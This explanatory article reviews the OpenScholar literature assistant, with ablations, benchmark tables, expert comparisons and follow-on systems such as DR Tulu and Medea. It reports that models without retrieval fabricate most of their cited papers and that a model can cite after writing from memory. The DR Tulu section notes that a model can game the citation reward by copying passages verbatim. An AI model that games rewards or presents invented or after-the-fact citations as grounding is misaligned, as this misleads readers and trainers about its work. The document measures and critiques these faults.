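| Version | OpenScholar-8B: correctness | OpenScholar-8B: citation F1 | OpenScholar-GPT-4o: correctness | OpenScholar-GPT-4o: citation F1 |
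|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Without reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Without self-feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Without the final citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B as the writer | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |

Without reranking, both versions lose around two-fifths of their citation F1, far more than they lose in correctness. When its passages are poor, a model can often still say something sensible about computer science from memory, but it can't cite support that the passages don't contain.

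Self-feedback clearly helped GPT-4o but made no real difference to the correctness of OpenScholar-8B, which scored 51.1 with and without it in the preprint's main results. Citation F1 was 2.3 points higher without feedback, although the preprint describes the effect on the small model as a limited drop. Asai and colleagues conclude that more powerful models benefit more from self-feedback. Another possibility, and one the team had hoped for, is that OpenScholar-8B had already learned from revised answers and so had less to gain from revising its own. Testing feedback on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B would help separate the two explanations, but the preprint doesn't report that test.

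The pipeline improved citations more than training the small model did. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B had a citation F1 of 26.1 when it was given passages from the same datastore, as in standard RAG. The full pipeline raised this to 42.3 without training the model that writes the answer, and training it raised the score to 47.9. Gaps of a point or two on 100 questions could be chance, but the 16-point gain from the pipeline and the loss from removing the reranker are too large to dismiss as chance.

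The benefit of training showed more clearly when the team varied the number of passages. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but beyond ten both its correctness and its citations got worse, and its citation F1 eventually fell to about 10. OpenScholar-8B still performed well with up to 20 passages, and its citation F1 stayed around 40 even with the longest inputs, similar to that of Llama 3.1 70B without the training. The ordinary 8B model had trouble using the text even though 20 passages come to only about 5,000 words, a small fraction of what Llama 3.1 can accept. This is another reason to use a good reranker, since a small model does better with a few relevant passages than with everything the search finds.

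All of these models date from 2024. A current model would probably handle long inputs better and might depend less on the reranker. Anyone can test this with the released code, since its instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, list reranking, self-feedback and the citation check as separate options.

### What the team released, and why it matters

The team released the weights of the writer, retriever and reranker along with the code. They also released both versions of the datastore, the search index, the training data and the benchmark. Asai said that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first open release of a complete pipeline for a scientific assistant. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1_OpenScholar-8B* lists the code and the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use and modify them, including commercially.

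This openness is especially useful in a system that cites sources, because a bad citation can have several causes. The right paper may be missing from the datastore, the retriever may have missed it, the reranker may have ranked it too low, or the model may have misread it. A researcher with the index and the code can check each stage, while a user of a closed product usually sees only the answer.

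Asai and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. They could not score the citations of Perplexity Pro, a commercial search assistant, because its interface did not provide the cited passages. They also tested PaperQA2, a research assistant, but its developers had not released their collection of papers. Asai's team had to assemble a substitute, which may have put PaperQA2 at a disadvantage.

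Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) says the goal was a system that scientists could "inspect, validate, and extend". Ai2 later made the full-text index available through Semantic Scholar's programming interface, so developers can search it without storing hundreds of millions of vectors themselves.

The experiments are hard to repeat exactly, even with everything released. OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4o, as the preprint acknowledges. OpenScholar-8B doesn't depend on GPT-4o, but it still uses Semantic Scholar and a commercial web search, and the results of both change over time.

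Ai2 has since removed a similar dependence from the training of its newer research agents, which search repeatedly as they work towards an answer. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, describes an agent trained by searching stored collections of web pages instead of the live web. In Ai2's experiments, this cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. It also gives researchers full control over what the agent can find during training. The finished agent can still search the live web.

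## How good are OpenScholar's answers, and can their citations be trusted?

To test OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues needed questions that draw on several papers and a way to mark essay-length answers. They built ScholarQABench, which they describe as 2,967 expert-written questions and 208 long answers in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Of these questions, 2,759 in biomedicine and neuroscience have no reference answer, so they can be used only to test citations. Another 100, in computer science, come with marking rubrics. The remaining 108, from a mix of fields, have full answers by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who spent just under an hour on each.

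### What the correctness score measures

The main results come from the 100 computer science questions. For each question, annotators searched the literature and listed an average of 4.4 ingredients of a good answer, marking each as essential or nice to have. They then read answers from four AI services, including GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, and could revise their lists.

A language model scores the answers. The ingredients account for 60% of the score, and an essential one counts twice as much as an optional one. The other 40% is for general qualities: length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources.

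"Correctness" is therefore a loose name for this score, which mostly measures coverage and presentation. No step checks whether each statement is true. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that systems without citations or excerpts tend to score low even when they do well on the other criteria. The annotators also often asked for background the question didn't strictly require, which language models are good at supplying. They had read the four services' answers, which may have biased the rubrics towards what those services write, although that would have helped OpenScholar's rivals GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro.

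The scores also depend on who writes the rubrics. When two annotators wrote separate rubrics for ten questions, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.79, which fell to 0.60 without the 40% of the score based on general criteria.

### The lead over GPT-4o and PaperQA2

OpenScholar-8B scored 51.1 for correctness, against 45.0 for GPT-4o and 45.6 for PaperQA2, which runs on GPT-4o. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), gives the leads as 6.1% and 5.5%, which are differences in points. The preprint's abstract gives them as 5% and 7%, although its results table has the same scores.

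| System | Correctness, computer science | Citation F1, computer science | Citation F1, mixed fields | Citation F1, biomedicine | Citation F1, neuroscience | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | $0.003 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 | $0.05 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 | $0.30–2.30 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary RAG | 52.4 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 | $0.01 |
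| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $0.006 |

The GPT-4o in the headline comparison had no access to papers. With passages from OpenScholar's datastore, it scored 52.4, slightly above OpenScholar-8B. OpenScholar-8B's advantages over GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval are better citations and a lower price.

The comparison with PaperQA2 is also closer than the headline suggests. PaperQA2 matched or beat OpenScholar-8B on citation F1 in three of the four sets, even though it used the substitute paper collection that Asai's team assembled. Its answers were much shorter, though, averaging 167 words and three citations on the mixed-field questions, compared with 579 words and nearly 22 citations for OpenScholar-8B. PaperQA2 also cost at least a hundred times as much per question.

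### Does the cited work exist?

Asai and colleagues asked models to answer without retrieval and list the papers they cited, then checked whether those papers existed. In computer science, GPT-4o listed 5.7 papers per answer, of which 78.7% were fabricated. In biomedicine, 94.8% were fabricated. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated 92.1% in computer science and 97.6% in biomedicine. Even when the papers were real, their abstracts seldom supported the claim, which is why GPT-4o's citation F1 is close to zero.

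OpenScholar-8B had no fabricated citations in either field, mainly because each citation number points to a passage that the system has retrieved.

This is the clearest benefit of retrieval in the evaluation, but the percentages are for 2024 models working without search, so they don't show how often a current assistant with a search engine invents a reference.

### Does the passage support the claim?

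Nature Asia contrasts GPT-4o's fabricated citations with OpenScholar's citation accuracy, which it calls "similar to that of human experts". Citation accuracy here means whether the cited papers support the claims, not just whether they exist. For the comparison with experts, Asai and colleagues ran the same automatic citation check on the 108 expert answers and on the systems' answers to the same questions, and the data are in the preprint's appendix.

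| Writer | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 44.4 | 41.5 | 6.0 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 42.5 | 43.2 | 21.6 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 38.0 | 37.1 | 9.8 |
| PaperQA2 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 3.1 |

The experts' F1 works out to 42.9, about the same as OpenScholar-8B's 42.8. The experts had to copy out the paragraph supporting each citation, so it is hard to believe that more than half of their statements lacked proper support, as their score implies if taken literally.

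The measure is probably too harsh. A small language model judges one sentence at a time, and Asai and colleagues found that a sentence without a citation often has its support in a neighbouring one. The judge must also make some mistakes. An F1 near 50 therefore doesn't show that half of OpenScholar's claims are unsupported. Matching the experts' score doesn't show that its citations are dependable either, because a noisy test can hide differences between writers. A person could have settled the matter by reading the passages, but the team left a detailed human check of citations to future work.

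### Is the claim true, and is the source a good one?

A passage can support a claim and still be outdated, marginal or wrong. ScholarQABench doesn't automatically test for this in long answers, so the best evidence comes from experts' comments. Some experts noted that OpenScholar cited old or less relevant papers instead of the standard ones.

On the question about cooling levitated nanoparticles, an expert preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer to the human one because it was more detailed. But the expert complained that it cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques, and that some of the papers it cited were not the most representative in the field. A newcomer could not easily notice either problem.

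Asai and colleagues also warn that OpenScholar's answers may contain factual errors or unsupported information, particularly with the 8B model, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

### What the experts preferred

Sixteen experts compared the systems' answers with the human answers to the 108 questions. Twelve of them had also written answers, but nobody judged their own questions. Their agreement on which answer was better was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The scores for coverage, organisation and relevance are out of five.

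| Writer | Preferred to human | Tie | Human preferred | Coverage | Organisation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 4.30 | 3.82 | 4.00 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 4.38 | 4.47 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 4.06 | 4.63 | 4.50 |

OpenScholar-8B won on coverage, though it scored below the human answers on organisation and relevance. GPT-4o on its own wrote the best-organised answers of the three systems but lost most of its comparisons because it left too much out.

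An obvious objection to the comparison with experts is that OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long, which gave them more room for coverage. The published version has different word counts. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports them as averages of 1,447 and 706 for the two OpenScholar systems and 424 for the humans.

To test whether length explained the experts' preference, the team had GPT-4o summarise OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to 50 questions, cutting them to about 333 words. Experts preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, close to the 76.8% for the full versions. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the result for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. The team did not repeat the test with OpenScholar-8B, whose lead was much smaller. A summary can also keep much of a long answer's breadth, so the test controls for word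 count more than for the amount of material the system had gathered.

The experts' ratings of answers also seem to have depended on what they were compared with. The published differences imply that the experts found about 84% of the human answers useful when shown beside GPT-4o's, but only about 58% of the same answers useful when shown beside OpenScholar-GPT-4o's. So the experts' preferences are more informative than their absolute scores.

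The experts' judgements show which overviews they preferred, not how accurate those overviews were. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that they may have focused on the quality of the writing without carefully checking facts or citations. When the team analysed 59 written explanations of these preferences, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. The human answers were also short and written in about an hour, so beating them is much easier than matching a published review. The team also cautions that 108 questions in three disciplines may not represent other fields, and does not claim that such systems can fully automate literature synthesis.

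### A newer benchmark and stronger systems

GPT-4o and the first set of rubrics are both long superseded. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ai2's suite of more than 2,400 research problems for AI agents. The suite includes ScholarQA-CS2, which has 100 computer science questions that people typed into OpenScholar's public demo.

The new score is the unweighted average of citation recall, citation precision, the share of paragraphs that are relevant, and coverage of the necessary points. A language model built the coverage rubrics by pooling points from ten systems' answers, so the rubrics no longer depend on two annotators' preferences.

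| System | ScholarQA-CS2 score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA with OpenAI's o3 | 88.7 | $2.93 |
| Asta Scholar QA with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | $0.13 |
| Elicit | 85.5 | – |
| Simple search agent with GPT-5 | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 58.0 | $0.004 |
| Simple search agent with GPT-4o | 53.3 | $0.10 |

OpenScholar-8B still scored slightly higher than a GPT-4o agent with search, at a small fraction of the cost, but it was far behind the 2025 systems. Ai2 says OpenScholar laid the groundwork for ScholarQA, which became the report writer in its Asta research assistant, and Asta's versions lead the table. Bragg and colleagues attribute the top tools' advantage to their citation scores.

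Ai2 made both the test and its highest-scoring systems, so the scores call for some caution. Bragg and colleagues checked one source of bias by rebuilding the rubrics without a given system's answers. Three of the five systems they tried this on lost an average of 2.5 points on coverage, or about 0.6 on the overall score.

A larger worry is that the score may not reflect what readers want. When experts clearly preferred one answer, the benchmark scores matched their preference 68.1% of the time. The experts also consistently ranked Elicit lower than its score would suggest.

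The citation measures don't check that a cited paper exists or that a quotation appears in it. Bragg and colleagues therefore discarded quotations from systems that had no access to the literature, since those systems would probably have invented them. So although ScholarQA-CS2 includes much newer models, it can't provide newer fabrication rates than those measured for GPT-4o.

### DR Tulu and searching in several steps

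OpenScholar follows the same sequence of steps for every question. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2025) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose its own sequence. At each step, the model can think, search for papers, search the web, open a page, or write its answer with citations. It can make up to ten searches or page visits, and can use the results of each to decide on the next.

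DR Tulu first learned from about 16,000 worked examples, mostly written by GPT-5, and then through reinforcement learning with rubrics that changed during training. A language model used search results to write the first criteria for each question. It then compared several of DR Tulu's attempts and added criteria that described their strengths and faults. The system kept the criteria that best separated good attempts from bad ones.

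There was also a separate reward for citations:

citation reward = 0.6 × citation F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that point to retrieved text

The second term discourages the model from citing text it never retrieved. A model can exploit the first by copying passages word for word, which raises its citation precision. The changing rubrics can penalise copying once it appears. When Shao's team switched off the citation reward partway through a run, performance stayed about the same, so the rubrics seem to account for most of the improvement.

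DR Tulu scored 88.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, compared with 79.6 for OpenAI Deep Research and 74.8 for GPT-5 with search, and cost about $0.002 per question. The result depended on training. With the same tools, the base model scored 57.2 untrained and 72.3 after learning from the worked examples. Ai2's fixed ScholarQA pipeline, which used the larger Claude Sonnet to write its answers, scored 87.7, so multi-step search brought no clear gain over a good pipeline on literature questions. DR Tulu was more adaptable, scoring 52.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, compared with 32.0 for ScholarQA.

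DR Tulu's citation recall and precision must average at least 76.6 on ScholarQA-CS2, because even with perfect marks for relevance and coverage it would need that average to reach its overall score of 88.3. That is well above OpenScholar's F1 of around 50, though the judge and the scoring rules are different. Shao and colleagues also trained DR Tulu partly on questions from OpenScholar's users, which gave it practice on the kind of question in the test.

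Comparisons with commercial products need similar care. ScholarQA-CS2 gives at most half marks for a citation without a supporting quotation, so a system that never supplies quotations can't score above 75 overall. This is a reasonable way to reward verifiability, but it can penalize a link to a good source. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open 30-billion-parameter agent, gave no citations and scored 46.5 of the 50 points available without them. Its answers were relevant and thorough, but readers couldn't trace the claims.

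A test with 47 questions from medical experts about harmful gene variants in genetic diseases measured whether answers were correct and, separately, whether their citations supported them. To check the citations, the evaluation compared cited claims with the original text of their sources. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both with search, recovered more of the experts' facts than DR Tulu did, but DR Tulu was competitive on the share of its cited claims that the sources fully supported.

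### Did the cited passage shape the answer?

A model can write a sentence from memory and then find a passage that agrees with it. The citation would be accurate, and a reader could use it to check the sentence. But the passage would not have influenced what the model wrote, so the answer could still reflect the gaps and biases of its training. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* (2026) lists this among the risks of automated reviews, alongside invented studies and findings credited to the wrong source.

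OpenScholar's final citation check can add citations to sentences the model has already written, and a noticeable part of OpenScholar-GPT-4o's citation F1 comes from these additions. But the model had the passages while drafting, so some of those sentences may well have drawn on them.

ScholarQABench and ScholarQA-CS2 can't distinguish the two cases because they score only the finished text. A direct test would be to change a key finding in a retrieved passage and check whether the answer changes too. The PopQA experiments showed that retrieved text can change a model's answer, but they didn't measure how often the passages cited in a long answer actually influenced it.

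### How an outside team uses it

In *Medea*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) use OpenScholar within a biomedical agent that suggests which genes a drug might target. The agent screens papers for relevance before OpenScholar summarises them, and a panel of language models then weighs the summary against analyses of biological data. The agent can decline to answer if the evidence is too thin.

With only its literature component, Medea declined to answer 77.6% of the time on average, because little research covers drug targets in specific types of cell. GPT-4o on its own declined 1.8% of the time and chose the wrong gene in 49% to 80% of cases, depending on the disease. The experiment tested the literature component as a whole, so it can't show how much OpenScholar contributed to Medea's higher rate of declining. The full agent, which combined the literature with the data analyses, was generally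 the most accurate.
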